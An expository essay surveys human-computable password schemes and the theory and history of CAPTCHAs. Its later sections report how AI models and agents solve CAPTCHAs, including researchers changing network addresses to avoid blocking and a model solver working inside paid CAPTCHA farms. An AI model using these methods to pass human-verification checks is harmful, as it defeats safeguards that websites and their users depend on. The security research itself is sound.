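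For letter substitution, the argument needs no hardness assumption. If Eve has never seen a G in a leaked example, all ten digits are equally likely for it, however powerful her computer is. To have a better than one in ten chance of guessing the password for a new name, she must have seen every letter of that name. The table gives the average number of leaked passwords she needs for this, and the lower number that holds for 90% of names.

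| Names drawn from | Average | Standard deviation | Holds for 90% of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 English words | 6.23 | 1.80 | 4 |
| Top 500 internet domains | 6.60 | 2.03 | 4 |
| Random seven-letter strings | 7.54 | 1.58 | 6 |

Blum and Vempala report the averages as $Q$, but the definition requires a chance below one in ten, and the last column is closer to meeting that requirement. Even so, the schemes are more secure than common practice. Someone who assigns ten passwords at random across all their accounts can expect to lose another account after fewer than four leaks.

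Blum and Vempala apply the same argument to the running sum, where it has a gap. Suppose Eve knows the digits for G, M, A and L but has never seen an I. For three of the ten possible values of I, the last two totals are both 5 or more, so Alice types neither and her password for GMAIL is just 23. If Eve guesses 23, she is right 30% of the time.

$Q$ also assumes that Eve gets only one guess. With one letter missing, ten guesses are always enough against letter substitution. The larger limitation is that the names must be random. In a comment under SciLogs' *Mental cryptography and good passwords*, a reader used similar names to attack another of Blum's mental schemes, in which Alice adds each letter's digit to the previous digit of the password and looks up the result in a secret table. A slide from one of Blum's lectures gave the passwords for BRAIN, TRAIN, GRAIN and DRAIN. Because these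 words differ only in their first letter, the reader could work out the secret table, which does reproduce the last four digits of all four passwords. Another reader replied that Blum himself had warned of attacks with chosen names. An adversary who runs a few websites can choose their names.

### Candidates without proofs

The letter-counting bound is the only security guarantee that Blum and Vempala prove for their schemes. They also propose a mental one-way function, which Alice can compute but Eve can't reverse within $10^{24}$ steps. Alice applies the running sum to a long name that everyone knows, and Eve has to recover the secret map from letters to digits. Their evidence that the function is secure is that they know of no attack that succeeds within that limit.

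Their mental pseudorandom generator uses the running sum to stretch a short random string into a longer one that should look random to a computer. They write that they have "no proof (not even one based on reasonable assumptions)" that it works, only "a hope". They do prove that if the starting string has ten digits, about $10^{16}$ operations are enough to break the generator, which would take 28 hours at the speed they assume for a laptop. The argument fails for 20 digits. They also offer a simpler generator and leave its security as an open question. Its output begins with the starting string, and its key has only ten digits, so an adversary can try all $10^{10}$ keys. At a few hundred steps per key, that takes a few trillion steps, far below the $10^{24}$ they allow adversaries elsewhere in the paper.

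### A scheme meant to survive hundreds of leaks

Six leaked passwords are not many for someone with dozens of accounts. In *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2016) aim for a scheme that stays secure after a hundred or more have leaked. To achieve this, they give up security against unlimited computing power and rely on a hardness assumption instead. They also assume Alice has a computer that displays pictures correctly but can't be trusted to keep information private.

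Alice memorises a random digit for each of $n$ pictures. The computer shows her a row of ten pictures, numbered 0 to 9, and $k_1 + k_2$ extra ones. She adds the digits of the first $k_1$ extra pictures modulo 10, and the result is the number of the picture she uses from the row. She adds that picture's digit to the digits of the other $k_2$ extra pictures, and the last digit of the sum is her answer. In the paper's example, with $k_1 = k_2 = 2$, lightning is 9 and a dog is 3, which make 12, so she takes picture number 2, whose digit is 7. A man standing on a globe is 4 and a kangaroo is 5, so the total is 16 and she answers 6. This takes nine operations: five recalls, three additions and one look-up. Ten such answers make a password. The challenges for an account never change and are public.

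The security definition is again a game. Eve sees $m$ random challenges with Alice's answers, then gets a new random challenge for a whole password. The scheme is secure if no efficient program can answer every part of the new challenge correctly with more than a stated small probability. Blocki and colleagues prove by reduction that forging passwords is about as hard as recovering Alice's secret map from pictures to digits. Anyone who forges passwords noticeably better than by guessing could also find a map that agrees with Alice's noticeably more often than chance.

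How hard that is depends on two kinds of attack. A statistical algorithm uses the examples only through quantities such as averages, and most standard methods, including local search, have a version that works this way. Blocki and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs roughly $n^{(k_2+1)/2}$ answers, leaving out logarithmic factors. Gaussian elimination, which broke the error-free parity protocol, isn't statistical, so this bound doesn't cover it. Eve can use it once she guesses the digits of the $k_1$ pictures that select from the row, because the rest is a plain sum. Only challenges with those pictures in the selecting positions are then useful to her, so she needs about $n^{k_1+1}$ answers. The hardness assumption is that no other efficient attack does better than these two.

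With 100 pictures and $k_1 = k_2 = 2$, the smaller bound is $100^{1.5} = 1{,}000$ answers, or 100 leaked passwords. That figure is only suggestive, because the theorem describes growth for large $n$, the kind of statement that Blum and Vempala reject for human computation. Blocki and colleagues illustrate the difference with the variant $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 3$, which has the better theoretical bound, $n^2$. An attacker willing to perform about $10^{\sqrt{n}}n^3$ steps needs only about $n^{1.5}$ answers against it. This attack is infeasible for large $n$, but for $n = 100$ it takes roughly $10^{16}$ steps, which is feasible.

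They therefore also attacked the scheme directly, with the kind of constraint-solving program that Golle and Wagner had used against Weinshall's picture schemes. Each run had two and a half days on a four-core computer with 4 GB of memory. These are the results for $k_1 = k_2 = 2$:

| Pictures | 50 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23.5 hours | 40 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
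| 30 | not run | unsolved | 2.3 hours | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 50 | not run | not run | not run | unsolved | 7 hours |
| 100 | not run | not run | not run | not run | unsolved |

Blocki and colleagues skipped the cases marked "not run" because they are harder than one the solver had already failed to solve. Five leaked passwords are enough to recover a map with 26 entries, the size of the alphabet, in a day. To stay secure after a hundred leaks, a user needs to memorise at least 50 pictures.

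They also published 18 challenges, each with a $20 prize for guessing any one of 20 passwords. As of September 2016, their own solver was credited with solving one, which had 30 pictures and 300 answers, and nobody had won the other 17. The unsolved challenges are weak evidence of security because the prizes were small and an attacker could easily exceed the solver's limit of two and a half days on an old desktop computer.

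### What people managed to do

The human figures for the picture scheme come from one person. The first author took about two hours to memorise digits for 100 pictures, and after practice he needed 7.5 seconds per answer. At that rate, a ten-digit password would take him 75 seconds, longer than Blum and Vempala allow. The paper suggests that Alice could memorise a word for each digit and type words instead, so that three to five answers would make a strong enough password. Blum and Vempala's limits are stipulations too. Their paper mentions one user, a man who adopted a scheme at 76, but gives no timings for him.

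In *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017) ran a trial with 66 American crowd workers, all with strong approval ratings for earlier tasks. They tested two simpler schemes. In the random-letter scheme, participants memorised a random consonant for each of the first 20 letters of the alphabet. In the three-word scheme, they chose three words and replaced each letter of a website's name with the next consonant after that letter in their words. Both groups added a fixed three-character ending to every password. After training and 15 practice logins, the researchers invited participants back six times over a month.

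| | Random-letter | Three-word |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 32 | 34 |
| Finished | 12 | 14 |
| Correct within three tries | 98% | 91% |
| Time for an eight-character password | 19 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Finishers who needed no reminder of the key in the last session | 25% | 42% |

Participants could press a button to see their secret key at any time, so the high success rates show that people can follow the recipe, but not whether they can do it from memory. Samadi and colleagues provided the button so that people would not secretly consult notes, as participants in the drinks-machine trial may have done. If success means finishing the study and not pressing the button in the last session, the schemes worked for 9% and 18% of the people who started. Samadi and colleagues offer these figures as lower bounds, since some people surely left for other reasons or pressed the button without needing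 it.

The three-word key is easier to remember but protects Alice less. Four days after training, 70% of the three-word group could write down their words perfectly, while only 31% of the random-letter group could recall at least 18 of their 20 letters. The estimated $Q$ is only between 3 and 4 for the three-word scheme, compared with 6.6 for random letters. Blum and Vempala cite this trial, together with Blocki's doctoral thesis, for their estimate that 30 minutes of concentrated effort is enough to memorise a digit for every letter. Participants did finish memorising within that time, taking a median of 13 minutes, but most had forgotten part of the key within days.

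### Does rehearsal make a memory permanent?

Blum and Vempala expect later practice to prevent such losses. In their model, an item stays in long-term memory for good if Alice rehearses it at intervals that keep doubling. They take this from an experiment by Woźniak and Gorzelańczyk in which students learned foreign vocabulary. In that experiment, however, the intervals grew by a factor that ranged from 1.5 for hard words to 4 for easy ones.

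In *Spaced Repetition and Mnemonics Enable Recall of Multiple Strong Passwords*, Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues (2014) tested rehearsal schedules on secrets meant for passwords. Most of their 578 participants memorised four short stories in which a famous person does something odd to an object, such as Bill Gates swallowing a bike on a beach. The computer picked the action and the object at random. Later, participants saw the person and the scene and had to recall the action and the object. They received the same payment whether or not they remembered.

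The best schedule began with a test after 12 hours and lengthened each interval by half, for ten tests over 158 days. An estimated 77% of people on this schedule remembered everything throughout. The estimate is the product of the success rates at successive tests among people who came back and had not yet failed. Of the 83 people who started the schedule, 36 (43%) are known to have passed all ten tests. The true rate for people who keep up their rehearsals is probably nearer 77%. When the researchers asked 61 people why they had missed their first test, none said they had expected to fail it.

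Two of the schedules doubled the interval each time, as the model prescribes. This helped most people remember a secret for months, but not permanently. With a first test after one day, multiplying the reported success rates gives an overall rate of about 59% over four months. Even among people who had passed the first two tests, about 18% forgot something later. With a first test after half an hour, which is closer to Blum and Vempala's advice, the overall rate is about 76%. However, only 14 of the 73 people who started that schedule passed every test, partly because many missed the short windows for returning on the first day.

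Recall also depended on how much people had to remember. On one schedule, everyone who kept returning remembered a single story for four months. Among people who had made no mistakes before the final test, 90% of those with two stories passed it, compared with 68% of those with four. Four stories contain eight secret words, while the picture scheme needs at least 50 random digits. Nobody in this trial tried to memorize that much.

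Regular use may make up for some of this, because Alice rehearses part of her key whenever she logs in. In an experiment by Bonneau and Schechter, summarised by Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues, people logged in 90 times over two weeks while a website gradually taught them a random 56-bit password. Three days after the experiment ended, 88% still remembered the whole password. Blocki and colleagues predict that a typical user of the picture scheme with 100 pictures would need only about two extra rehearsals in the first year, while someone who rarely logs in would need about 71. These predictions assume that a person who rehearses on schedule never forgets.

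## How CAPTCHAs turn a gap between people and programs into an assumption

A CAPTCHA needs a task that is easy enough for an unaided person, as in the login protocols above, but also too hard for a program. Website operators had begun to want such tests by November 1999, when the site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own universities. Both ended with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000.

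Von Ahn and colleagues published the formal definition of a CAPTCHA in 2003. They concede that nobody can prove that no program can pass a test that people pass, because they count the human brain as a program that passes it. Their definition therefore requires a weaker proof, that any program that passes the test could be used to solve a problem AI researchers have not yet solved.

### The definition, piece by piece

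A test is a program $V$, run by Bob, that sends a challenge and then accepts or rejects the reply. The success of a person or program is the probability that $V$ accepts. The definition of a CAPTCHA has four parts:

- A test is $(\alpha, \beta)$-human executable if at least a share $\alpha$ of the population has success greater than $\beta$. (In Hopper and Blum's definition, $\alpha$ was the share of people who could not do the task.) There is no time limit, although von Ahn and colleagues say that a slow test would probably be useless.
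- An AI problem is a triple $(S, D, f)$. $S$ is the set of instances, $D$ is the probability distribution from which they are drawn, and $f$ gives the right answer to each. For example, $S$ could be a set of pictures of distorted words, $D$ the procedure that picks a word and distorts it, and $f$ the word itself. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with probability above $\delta$, even if it takes them hundreds of years.
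- The problem is $(\delta, \tau)$-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least $\delta$ within time $\tau$, and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find" one that does.
- An $(\alpha, \beta, \eta)$-CAPTCHA is an $(\alpha, \beta)$-human executable test with a reduction to a $(\delta, \tau)$-hard AI problem. The reduction is a program $A$ that can use any program $B$ with success above $\eta$ on the test to solve the AI problem with probability at least $\delta$ in time $\tau$, including the time $B$ takes.

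The reduction serves the same purpose as the one for the challenge-response login, but uses an AI problem in place of the pseudorandom function. If the problem is hard, no current program passes the test more often than $\eta$, while most people pass more often than $\beta$. Bob relies on the gap $\beta - \eta$.

Everything about a CAPTCHA must be public except the random choices $V$ makes each time. Von Ahn and colleagues describe a test that picks a paragraph from either a secret book or a text generator and asks whether it makes sense. It might well tell people from programs, but it is not a CAPTCHA, because an adversary who got the book could pass without any advance in AI.

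### Two image problems and their reductions

Von Ahn and colleagues base their tests on two families of problems. In P1, a computer picks an image from a known collection and distorts it at random, and the solver must identify the original. In P2, the solver only has to give a label, such as the word or the animal in the picture. People must be able to recognize the distorted images easily, and there must be too many possible distortions for a program to try them all.

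The PIX test shows a distorted image and asks for its label. One version shows an animal and offers twenty possible answers. The word tests at Yahoo! and Hotmail were also PIX tests. The reduction is immediate because passing the test is the same task as solving P2. The theorem therefore gives Bob no reason to trust the test beyond his belief that this particular version of P2 is hard.

A second test, MATCHA, has a less obvious reduction. It shows two images, the second of them distorted, and asks whether they come from the same original. They do so half the time. A correct "yes" passes, a wrong answer fails, and a correct "no" leads to another round. To solve P1 with a program that is good at MATCHA, one compares the distorted image with every image in the collection and picks at random among those for which the program answers "yes". False matches add up in a large collection. If it has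 $N$ images and the program passes MATCHA with probability $\eta$, the method solves P1 with probability at least

$$\frac{\eta}{1 + 2N(1-\eta)}.$$

With 1,000 images, a program that passes 99% of the time is only guaranteed to solve P1 at least 4.7% of the time, which is still much better than the 0.1% from guessing.

The theorem that turns this bound into a CAPTCHA contains an error. For 1,000 images and $\delta = 5\%$, its formula gives an $\eta$ of about 5%, which is too low because a program that always answers "yes" passes half the time. The bound above gives an $\eta$ of about 99%, so under this assumption MATCHA has a proven gap only if people pass more than 99% of the time.

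### Widening the gap by repetition

A test that programs pass 10% of the time is of little use against a script that can try thousands of times. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest requiring two passes in a row, which lowers a program's chance to 1%. But it also lowers the chance to 81% for a person who passes a single test 90% of the time. They therefore define a version in which Bob gives $m$ tests one after another and accepts anyone who passes more than $k$ of them.

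If Bob requires two passes out of three, the person gets in with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$. The program gets in with probability $0.1^3 + 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.028$. Bob can widen any positive gap in this way until both error rates are below a chosen $\varepsilon$. The number of tests needed is at most proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(\beta-\eta)^2$, so halving the gap can quadruple the number of tests.

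The next table shows how many tests it takes to keep both error rates at or below 5% when people pass a single test 90% of the time. The figures come from the binomial distribution, with a normal approximation for 80% and 85%.

| Program's success on one test | Tests in a row | Passes required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 33% | 7 | 5 |
| 50% | 13 | 10 |
| 80% | about 130 | about 86% |
| 85% | about 470 | about 88% |
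| 90% | no number is enough | |

In *Distinguishing Distributions Using Chernoff Information*, Baignères, Sepehrdad and Vaudenay (2010) consider a program that passes each test 33% of the time and find that the two error rates add up to 6.9% after seven tests. They write that four passes are enough, but their formula requires five. With four, the program would get in about 17% of the time.

The 80% row was already realistic in 2003, because Mori and Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo!'s word test about that often. At ten seconds each, 130 tests would take more than 20 minutes. The calculation also assumes that people do as well on the last test as on the first, which is doubtful.

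Repetition does not guarantee that people outside the share $\alpha$ will pass. Someone with poor eyesight who passes a single test 70% of the time would pass the two-out-of-three version 78% of the time. She would almost never pass the 130-test version, because at that threshold Bob can't tell her from a program.

Bob could save time by showing all the tests on one page, but this makes the proof much harder. When the tests come one after another, a program can let each answer depend on earlier ones, but Baignères and colleagues prove that it gains little by this as long as there are few tests. For tests shown together, Canetti, Halevi and Steiner prove in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles* that if no efficient program solves one puzzle with probability much above $\varepsilon$, none solves all $n$ with probability much above $\varepsilon^n$. Their result concerns solving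 every puzzle, which people also often fail to do.

Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2008), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, gave the first proof for tests that are shown all at once and passed by reaching a threshold score. Their reduction hides the puzzle to be solved among others that it generated itself, so it can check the answers to those. It runs the program on the whole batch, and the fewer mistakes the program makes on the other puzzles, the more weight the reduction gives to its answer to the real one. The guarantee is too loose for websites. In the 33% example, Baignères and colleagues calculate that the original version of this bound guarantees nothing for 100 tests and a total error of at most 1.9% for 5,000. If the tests are given one after another, 100 are enough to reduce the total error to about one in 30 billion.

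### An assumption with an expiry date

A hard AI problem is defined as one that no current program solves and that the AI community agrees is hard, whereas an ordinary hardness assumption also covers programs that nobody has written yet. A test can therefore stop being a CAPTCHA without changing. If a spammer privately writes a program that solves the problem, the assumption is already false, although the AI community may still agree that the problem is hard.

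Von Ahn and colleagues accept that this is a more questionable foundation than $P \neq NP$, since many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They reply that cryptographers also rely on agreement when they assume nobody can factor 1024-bit numbers. A quantum computer might make factoring easy, and Shamir and Tromer had already proposed a machine that could factor numbers of that size for about ten million dollars in materials.

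The comparison is fair in that neither assumption has been proved. The two differ more in what a designer can do when the security margin shrinks. Longer numbers require a little more work from an honest user's computer and vastly more from the attacker's. AI problems have no such security parameter. Von Ahn and colleagues offer repetition as a rough equivalent, but every extra test takes as much effort from the honest person as from the program. Repetition also works only if people pass the test more often than programs do, and for any fixed test that gap tends to shrink, because the best program's success rate can only rise while people's stays roughly where it was measured.

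One of their three further replies is that a new program that can pass a test doesn't affect the test's past uses, so a login or sign-up test has to stop programs for only a few minutes.

Designers can also switch to a new problem when programs learn to solve the old one, but only if they have a supply of suitable problems. A computer must be able to generate each instance and its answer. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted tests based on understanding text, partly because people with impaired sight or hearing can't take tests based on images or sound. They found that programs were about equally good at writing text and at judging it, so a computer could not produce test material that other programs would fail to judge. They had also tried Bongard problems, a kind of visual logic puzzle, but programs had since become better at these than people.

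Their best-known reply is that a CAPTCHA is a win-win. Either nobody breaks it and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. For example, they prove that a solution to P1 or P2 would let two people communicate secretly through ordinary pictures, even if a censor distorts every picture on the way. The sender and the receiver share a key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each label. To send a bit, the sender draws a random picture and sends it if its label has the right value. Otherwise she sends a second random picture, whatever its value. She repeats this many times for each bit. The receiver's program recovers the labels despite the distortion and takes the majority value as the intended bit. To anyone without the key, the pictures look like a random selection.

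The win-win argument depends on the reduction, which guarantees only that a break solves the stated problem, with its particular images and distortions. There was no proof that a program able to pass Yahoo!'s test could read text distorted in other ways, although Mori and Malik claimed that their method was a significant advance in text recognition generally. The two wins also go to different people. A website flooded with fake accounts gains nothing from progress in machine vision, and if the attacker keeps the program secret, nobody else benefits from that progress either.

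The argument also omits a third outcome, in which the AI problem stays unsolved and the attacker pays people to take the tests or tricks them into it. A script can fill in the sign-up form, forward the picture to a person and type in the reply. The definition does not cover this attacker, because the bound $\eta$ applies to programs working alone. Strictly speaking, the CAPTCHA has not failed, since a person did read the picture. But Bob wanted to limit how many accounts one party can open, so he also needs the human assumption that labour is too scarce or too expensive to buy in bulk.

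### People as an oracle

Later cryptographers included human help among the adversary's stated powers. They represented the helpers with an oracle, which in a proof is a black box that returns answers to a program's queries.

In *Mitigating Dictionary Attacks on Password-Protected Local Storage* (2006), Canetti, Halevi and Steiner analysed a way to protect encrypted files on a laptop, assuming that people can solve some puzzles that programs can't. An attacker who copies the disk can try a list of likely passwords. Their scheme therefore stores many puzzles on the disk without the solutions. The user's password selects a few of them, she solves these, and the computer derives the encryption key from the password and her answers. The attacker then needs human help for nearly every password he tries.

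In this proof, a person is a fixed function $H$ that returns one answer for each puzzle. Canetti and colleagues assume the following:

- The user always gives the same answer to the same puzzle. The answer doesn't have to be correct in any objective sense, so a puzzle could ask which of several faces looks most like a relative.
- A program without human help can't tell her answer from a random one drawn from a sufficiently varied set.
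- Anyone the attacker recruits gives exactly the answers she would give. This favours the attacker.
- The recruits do nothing except solve puzzles, and they solve at most $q$ of them.
- The attacker asks only about puzzles that are on the disk, and never about altered copies. Canetti and colleagues call such an adversary conservative.

They present the model as a simplification and write that "we do not even have good models for describing honest human participants", let alone malicious ones.

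In their example, a DVD holds about a million puzzles, the user solves eight, and her password is one of a million likely ones. An attacker who gets 10,000 puzzles solved has at most a 0.9% chance of learning enough to attack the key. The obvious strategy of getting four puzzles solved for each of 2,500 passwords succeeds 0.25% of the time.

Canetti and colleagues consider 10,000 puzzles a safe limit in most settings, though perhaps not all. At ten seconds per puzzle, one person could solve that many in about 28 hours. Solving all million puzzles, which would let the attacker test every likely password, would take about 2,800 hours, or less than a year and a half of full-time work. The assumption that the user always gives the same answer to a puzzle is also demanding. If she repeats her earlier answer to each puzzle 90% of the time, she gets all eight right in only 43% of attempts. The computer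 has discarded the solutions, so it can't show her which answer was wrong.

The argument that a CAPTCHA has to hold only briefly does not apply here either, because an attacker can copy the disk today and wait for a program that solves the puzzles. Nor does it apply to the scheme in *Human Public-Key Encryption* (Ferradi, Géraud and Naccache, 2016), which replaces the usual hardness assumptions with refined CAPTCHA assumptions and has the sender solve one CAPTCHA to encrypt a message. The storage scheme seems to have had little practical influence, and a cryptography blog discusses it under the title *Neat research ideas that went nowhere*.

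The restriction to conservative adversaries is especially hard to defend, because anyone can change a few pixels of a picture before showing it to a helper. In *Cryptography Using Captcha Puzzles* (2013), Kumarasubramanian, Ostrovsky and colleagues replaced it with an assumption about what people can recognise. They also model the person as a function, now with a single correct solution for each puzzle, and count each query as one step of computing time. The attacker may ask about any puzzle, altered or not. However, they assume that if he receives one of two random puzzles and solves it with human help, someone who sees his questions and can also consult a person will be able to tell which of the two he had. They call such puzzles human-extractable.

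They use this property to build a commitment scheme, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, in which Alice fixes a bit now and reveals it later without being able to change it:

1. Bob generates two puzzles, numbered 0 and 1, with their solutions.
2. Alice obtains the puzzle whose number is her bit, through a protocol that hides her choice from Bob and the other puzzle from her.
3. She has a person solve it, and sends Bob the solution in an ordinary cryptographic commitment.
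4. To reveal the bit, she opens the commitment, and Bob checks which puzzle the solution fits.

Bob learns nothing before the last step, but anyone who sees what Alice asked her helper can work out the bit at once. Security proofs often require a way to find out what a party has committed to. Reading the questions avoids the usual method of rewinding that party's program and running it again, which causes trouble when many protocols run at the same time.

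Unlike many cryptographic assumptions of this kind, human-extractability can be tested. Kumarasubramanian and colleagues suggest showing people the attacker's questions and asking them to match these to one of the two puzzles, but report no such trial. They also list several weaknesses. Solutions have to get longer as the security level rises, and people may not be able to give long answers consistently. Puzzles with few possible answers don't work, because an attacker could hide the real puzzle by asking about many puzzles that together cover every answer. The model also fixes how people and computers communicate, and Kumarasubramanian and colleagues do not know how to define a malicious human who ignores those rules.

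The security results that the oracle makes possible depend on who else can use it. Kumarasubramanian and colleagues studied this in a framework that treats everything running alongside a protocol as one additional party, the environment. If the environment can reach people only through the adversary, the security proof can use every question the environment sends them, and secure protocols exist for any task that a computer can perform efficiently. If the environment has private access to people, secure protocols are impossible for most tasks. The second case looks more like ordinary life, where an attacker's accomplices can privately ask a friend for help.

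## What happened to the CAPTCHA assumption

A CAPTCHA relies on a gap between how often people pass and how often programs do, and researchers have been measuring both rates for more than twenty years. Programs have caught up with people, or nearly so, on many older tests. The widest remaining gaps are on new puzzles, which their designers kept because a current model failed them.

### From distorted words to photographs

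Distorted text was the first kind of test to fail. Mori and Malik's program could already read Yahoo!'s version in 2003, and in 2014 Bursztein and colleagues published a generic solver for text CAPTCHAs. Three years later, the AI company Vicarious tested a new model on Google's reCAPTCHA. According to Inside Science's *BRIEF* (2017), the model read 66.6% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 87.4% for people.

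By then Google had turned to photographs. In reCAPTCHA v2, introduced in 2014, the user ticks a box, and if her behaviour looks suspicious she also has to pick out objects in pictures. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis solved 70% of these puzzles in 2016 with inexpensive methods, and Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved 100% in 2024. Rambler's Russian summary of Sun's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (2026) gives both rates and adds that the researchers changed their computer's network address for each attempt, because the service blocks an address that solves many puzzles or gives it harder ones. The pictures no longer kept programs out, and any remaining protection came from the service's records of who was making the attempts.

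### Why recent scores disagree

Those attackers built a program for one kind of puzzle. Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested general-purpose models that accept both images and text, and the results vary widely.

In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a solver called Halligan on such a model. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles (60.7%) of 26 types without training on any of them. Their project page gives a median of 4.5 seconds to find an answer and 6.3 to enter it, while people take between 3.1 and 42 seconds.

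Models did worse on Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 20 puzzle types. The best agent solved 40% and people solved 93.3%, according to *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the benchmark's creators study. In *COGNITION* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested seven models on 18 of the same types. The models averaged 42.3%, and the best, GPT-5, reached 60.7% with improved instructions. In *Reasoning under Vision* (2025), Song, Chang and colleagues report about 15.7% for existing models and 83.9% for their own system on seven CAPTCHA types.

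Two studies from 2026 used newer models. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 90.0%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used new puzzles of the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on such puzzles, and it scored 71.7%.

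| Study | Puzzle types | What the program had to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 20 | operate a web page | 40% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 26 | operate a web page | 60.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | look at pictures and reply in text | 60.7% |
| Song, Chang and colleagues | 7 | click on the right places | 83.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | operate a web page from screenshots | 71.7% |
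| Song, Su and colleagues | 10 | operate a web page | 90.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. The 15.7% in *Reasoning under Vision* matches the mean of all ten models in its results, two of which solved nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone averaged 60% on the same puzzles. The mean across models has little bearing on security because an attacker will pick the strongest one. Scores vary widely even among one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35.4% on the puzzles where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0%.

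The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's o3 averaged about 6% in *Reasoning under Vision* when it answered directly, but the system that Song, Chang and colleagues built on o3 averaged 78%. In *CaptchaArena*, the small model scored 11.4% before training, mostly because it didn't finish. It averaged 56.6% on the four CAPTCHA types that submit the answer automatically and at most 0.5% on the sixteen that require a button press. These failures are weak evidence about whether the model could see the answer, and training removed most of them.

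Grading differs too. More than a quarter of Halligan's failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count wrong by one. A website that allows more error to accommodate users' shaky hands would accept some of these answers. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate solver for each type of CAPTCHA, so their results show what a dedicated attacker can do to one design and are not comparable with the scores of a general model.

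*HLL* shows most clearly how the gap depends on the test. On distorted text, the original CAPTCHA task, four of the five leading models scored 100% and the fifth scored 97.75%. The best score on clicking icons in a given order was 55.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0% overall but 62% on harder variants of five CAPTCHA types. When Song, Su and colleagues accepted a right answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it looked like a proper solution, no model averaged above 45.0%. Their main results include no human scores, so they don't show how many honest users this rule would reject.

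*CaptchaArena* does include people, who solved 94.1% of the puzzles. If that figure and the trained model's 71.7% are both right, Bob could still tell people from the model by repeating the test. To keep both error rates below 5%, he would have to set each visitor 30 puzzles and require 26 correct answers, which would take five minutes at ten seconds per puzzle.

### Puzzles selected because models fail them

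Bob can also change the puzzle. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with Open CaptchaWorld, reports that newer models had overtaken that earlier set of puzzles in less than a year. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one of the simpler types and 80–90% of a harder type called Bingo. The paper therefore introduces 27 new types, which require the solver to judge shadows or reflections, follow moving shapes, count holes or drag pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best of six models, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, solved 5.9%.

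This is the largest gap in the recent literature, but the selection procedure helped to produce it. Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot sample and people solved more than 90%. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the five models not used in the filtering did about as badly. The result also calls for caution because all six models used the same agent software, Browser-Use. According to Zhang and colleagues, that software can't perform some fine movements, and every agent using it scored zero on six of the 18 types in another benchmark. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 different software, its score on a smaller set rose from 1.5% to 4.4%, which is still very low, though the model had no training on these puzzles.

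Training may close much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues raised their small model's score from 11.4% to 70.5% by training it on 600 puzzles of each type, and a further stage of training added about a point. Liu and colleagues can generate unlimited puzzles with answers for nearly all their types, and they present this as a strength because nobody can memorise them all. But a CAPTCHA's generator is supposed to be public, so an attacker could use it to produce unlimited labelled training examples. Nobody has reported how well the new types resist a solver trained that way.

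### How well people do

The human scores run from 87.4% on reCAPTCHA's text to 98.8% on the newest puzzles. Each score comes from a different test, and some of the samples are tiny, so they don't show that people are improving. The 94.1% in *CaptchaArena* comes from two annotators. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, people scored either 90% or 100% on every type, which suggests about ten attempts at each. These participants had also agreed to solve puzzles, so their success rates don't count a shopper who sees a CAPTCHA at the checkout and leaves without trying it.

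Paid solvers' accuracy provides a rough check on benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues, summarising measurements published between 2010 and 2024, put the accuracy of commercial solving services at about 80–90% on the first attempt. If people who solve CAPTCHAs for a living fail at least one time in ten, benchmark scores of 94% or more may overstate what an ordinary visitor achieves. However, the services and the benchmarks involve different puzzles, and a hurried worker may be less careful than a volunteer.

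An average also doesn't show who fails. Critics have called CAPTCHAs discriminatory, especially against people with poor sight, according to Rambler's summary of Sun's article. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may burden people with disabilities more than others. The new types make this problem hard to avoid because they exploit models' weakness at judging depth, following motion and placing the pointer precisely. A blind visitor can't do the visual tasks, and someone with a tremor may know where a piece belongs but be unable to drop it there. In terms of the formal definition, a designer can raise the success rate among those who can take the test while reducing the share of the population it covers.

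### Hiring people to pass

The formal definition leaves out attackers who pay people to solve puzzles, though services that sell this labour are well established. Teoh and colleagues signed the solver Halligan into several of these "CAPTCHA farms" in place of a human worker, and over 30 days it solved 70.6% of the puzzles, none of which it had seen before. Wang and colleagues report that some services now use both models and human workers, so a customer may not know whether a person or a model solved a puzzle.

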